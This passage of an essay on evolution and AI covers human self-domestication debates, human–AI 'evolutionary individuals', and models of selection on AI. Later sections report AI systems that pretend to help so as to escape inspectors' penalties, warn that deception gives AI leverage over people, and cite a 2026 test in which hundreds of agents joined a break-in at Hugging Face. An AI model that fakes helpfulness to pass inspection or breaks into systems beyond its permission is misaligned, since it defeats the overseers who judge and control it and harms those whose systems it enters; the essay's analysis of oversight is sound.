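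Wrangham admits several weaknesses in his explanation. Theorists have not worked out when followers would gain by killing a leader, who may be useful to them. Nobody knows how often Ice Age groups executed anyone, and *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes his admission that calculating the strength of selection is "impossible". Chimpanzees also kill members of their own groups but have not become gentle, and he attributes this to their lack of language. Reduced aggression may also have had other causes. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reviews nine leading explanations, one of which is that women preferred calmer men. Among bonobos, which are much less aggressive than chimpanzees, females band together to defeat aggressive males.

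The physical evidence for human self-domestication is mostly that modern people have shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans, as many domestic animals do compared with their wild ancestors. This argument relies on the domestication syndrome, for which the Siberian foxes are rather poor evidence. If breeding for tameness does not reliably shorten faces, short faces are weak evidence of tameness. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*, which favours self-domestication, concedes that critics dispute both the syndrome and the neural crest explanation for it. Heavier skulls might once have helped people use their teeth as tools, but *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* gives reasons to doubt this too, and notes that researchers have generally lacked a convincing explanation.

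Researchers also disagree about whether human brains have shrunk, though Brooks treats the shrinkage as fact. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated it to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on what others knew, much as ants rely on their colony. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the data and found no shrinkage. Of 987 specimens, only 23 came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, while more than half came from the most recent century. When they averaged the specimens within each century, brain size stayed level for 300,000 years.

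DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method can give one odd skull as much weight as hundreds of others. They compared Ice Age skulls with later ones and put the loss at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, from an Ice Age average of 1,458. Studies going back to 1934 had found similar declines. The reply makes a good case that brains are smaller than they were in the Ice Age, but a weaker one for when they shrank. Bodies shrank over the same period, which may explain part of the change. A smaller brain also wouldn't establish that people became more docile, since the tame foxes did not have smaller brains.

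Self-domestication is a possible but uncertain precedent for selection on human docility. A government could use AI to find troublemakers and lock them up young, and Darwin noted that imprisoned criminals cannot freely pass on their qualities. But such a government would frighten most people into obedience within a few years, long before it noticeably changed the population's genes.

### Could people and AI become one evolving unit?

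Domestication leaves humans and animals as separate populations. In 2025 Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in *PNAS* whether people and AI might instead become a single "evolutionary individual", a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole because its parts reproduce together. Complex cells began this way, when two kinds of microbe merged.

Rainey and Hochberg's paper opens by imagining an AI that spreads through society without copying itself and lasts because it coordinates people well (reprinted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists what they see as early signs: AI already influences who finds a partner or a job, people train AI that then changes their behaviour, and managing without it may become harder.

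These are signs of influence and dependence, which do not by themselves make a joint unit. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a stricter test. Combinations of people and AI would have to differ from one another, produce new combinations and pass on their differences. He considers three routes by which people and AI might approach or pass this test:

- **Lasting AI.** An AI never reproduces but improves through retraining, as today's large models do, and changes which people do well. Selection still acts on people, because nothing produces new human–AI combinations. A society that let people have children only in combination with a particular AI would come close to the line.
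- **Self-copying AI.** AI systems reproduce and evolve separately, then form partnerships with people, as two species sometimes do. Their interests could diverge, so the partnership would need ways to punish cheats.
- **Inherited AI.** Each child receives an AI derived from the ones its parents used, an idea from Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Families would then pass on their AI along with their genes, and the combinations that worked best could leave more descendants. Rainey thinks this is the clearest candidate.

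People would not stay in charge just because they made AI. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey thinks people could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Hochberg sounds less worried, and in the institute's article he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening".

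Rainey's paper only sets out how to recognise such a merger and does not forecast one, according to *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026). A joint unit need not have a joint mind, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more it would need to count as one thinker. If AI passed from parents to children, selection on the families would be as slow as other human evolution, but companies could change much faster.

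### Competition as a substitute for inheritance

Businesses differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey points out that AI could change this. If an AI system contains a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, the owners can copy it, hire new people to work with it and get a second company much like the first. Companies that copied themselves well would spread, and they would probably hire, train and keep people who went along with the AI.

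Suppose half of a company's staff would overrule its AI when they thought it was wrong. A fifth of the staff leave each year, and the company replaces them only with people who defer to the AI. After five years, just 16% would overrule it, so the workforce has become much more docile without any individual employee changing.

Competition between individuals can have a similar effect. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who try to copy the most skilled person they can find. AI helps them copy more accurately but makes their results more alike, so fewer of them find something better by chance. Some use AI for suggestions, and others let it do most of the work. In one comparison, the population that let AI do most of the work was ahead at first, but the one that used it for suggestions overtook it after 18 rounds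 of learning.

In a simulated mixed population, people switched to whichever approach made others more skilled at the time, and letting AI do the work became the dominant approach. Using AI only for suggestions could spread if people belonged to separate groups and learned almost entirely from members of their own group. The simulation relies on assumed numbers, but it illustrates how people can each make a sensible choice and together end up worse off.

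This kind of competition resembles natural selection in that successful practices spread, but a losing company can copy the winner instead of failing. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) notes that institutions pass knowledge to one another as well as to their successors. This copying between institutions makes change much faster than genetic evolution, and easier to undo. A new owner can drop a hiring policy in a month, whereas feral sheep need generations to start shedding their wool again. People who leave a company also take their judgement with them, although this won't help them much if every employer wants staff who defer to AI.

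### Where people differ from livestock

A ewe usually has one owner, and the foxes had a breeding team with one aim. AI comes from rival companies, and Brooks deliberately considers many kinds of AI rather than a single opponent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the way developers select AI would not give it a desire for power, because they select it for pleasing its users. But domestication can happen without anyone planning it, as it did with the cats around farms. Rival companies that all favour models people return to will also push AI in much the same direction. As AI becomes more capable, the protection that comes from having many suppliers would weaken if one company pulled far ahead or the systems began to coordinate, but it could grow if good models became cheap and common.

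People built the niche they share with AI and can change it, whereas wolves could not redesign a hunters' camp. People can restrict what a model does or switch it off, but they still have to judge which models to restrict. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that lose a share of their new copies whenever inspectors judge them selfish. In its example, an AI that really helps people makes 10% fewer copies, one that pretends to help makes 15% fewer, and inspectors make a mistake one time in ten. Openly selfish systems grow fastest if the penalty is less than about 12% of the new copies. Pretenders grow fastest if it is more than about 56%, because inspectors mistakenly punish some helpful systems.

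More capable AI would probably lose less by pretending. If that loss fell from 15% to 11%, no penalty in this example would favour real helpfulness. More accurate inspection would widen the range of penalties that work, so people's power to alter the niche depends on whether testing improves as fast as the models do.

A chatbot also has a company behind it that regulators can fine and customers can sue, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for what street dogs eat. The company normally controls the copying of its models too. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the biologists who warn about evolvable AI want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete". More capable agents are already weakening companies' control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging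 Face. Tighter central control would help to prevent this, but would also give whoever held it more power over everyone who relied on AI.

Unlike sheep, people can discuss what is happening to them, bargain, pass laws and refuse together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Lo and Zhao note that working out which AI systems deserve support takes effort but benefits everybody, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Laws can solve this problem the way governments deal with similar ones, by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors. The screenwriters' strike worked only because studios needed screenwriters, so more capable AI would weaken strikes, although it would not stop people from speaking or voting.

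AI still needs people to make its chips, supply its power and repair its data centres. Samuel Butler expected this need to make machines kind. Lo and Zhao tested his idea and found that the need rewards kindness only if people favour the systems that helped them. If helping people instead makes them better able to support AI in general, a selfish system gains as much as a helpful one without the burden of helping.

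Helpful AI models might become more common than selfish ones after a breakdown. Copies of a model share the same design and often the same computers, so one fault can stop most of them at once, and people can choose which to restore. In a simplified example, a helpful model and a selfish one start with equal numbers of copies, but the helpful model's number falls 10% relative to the selfish model's each round. After ten rounds, the helpful model has 35% as many copies as its rival. If a fault then stops both and people restore 80% of the helpful copies but 10% of the selfish ones, the helpful model becomes almost three times as common as the other. But if the selfish model could restore 70% of its own copies, it would remain about two and a half times as common as the helpful one.

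More capable AI would weaken this protection most directly by taking over the repairs. It might also get people's help by deceiving them instead of earning it, since Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives AI leverage over people. But as long as AI cannot restore itself, its need for people limits the harm it does. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI population with this need cannot drive people to extinction. As it spreads, people decline until too few remain to repair it after a failure. The AI population then collapses, and people recover until it spreads again.
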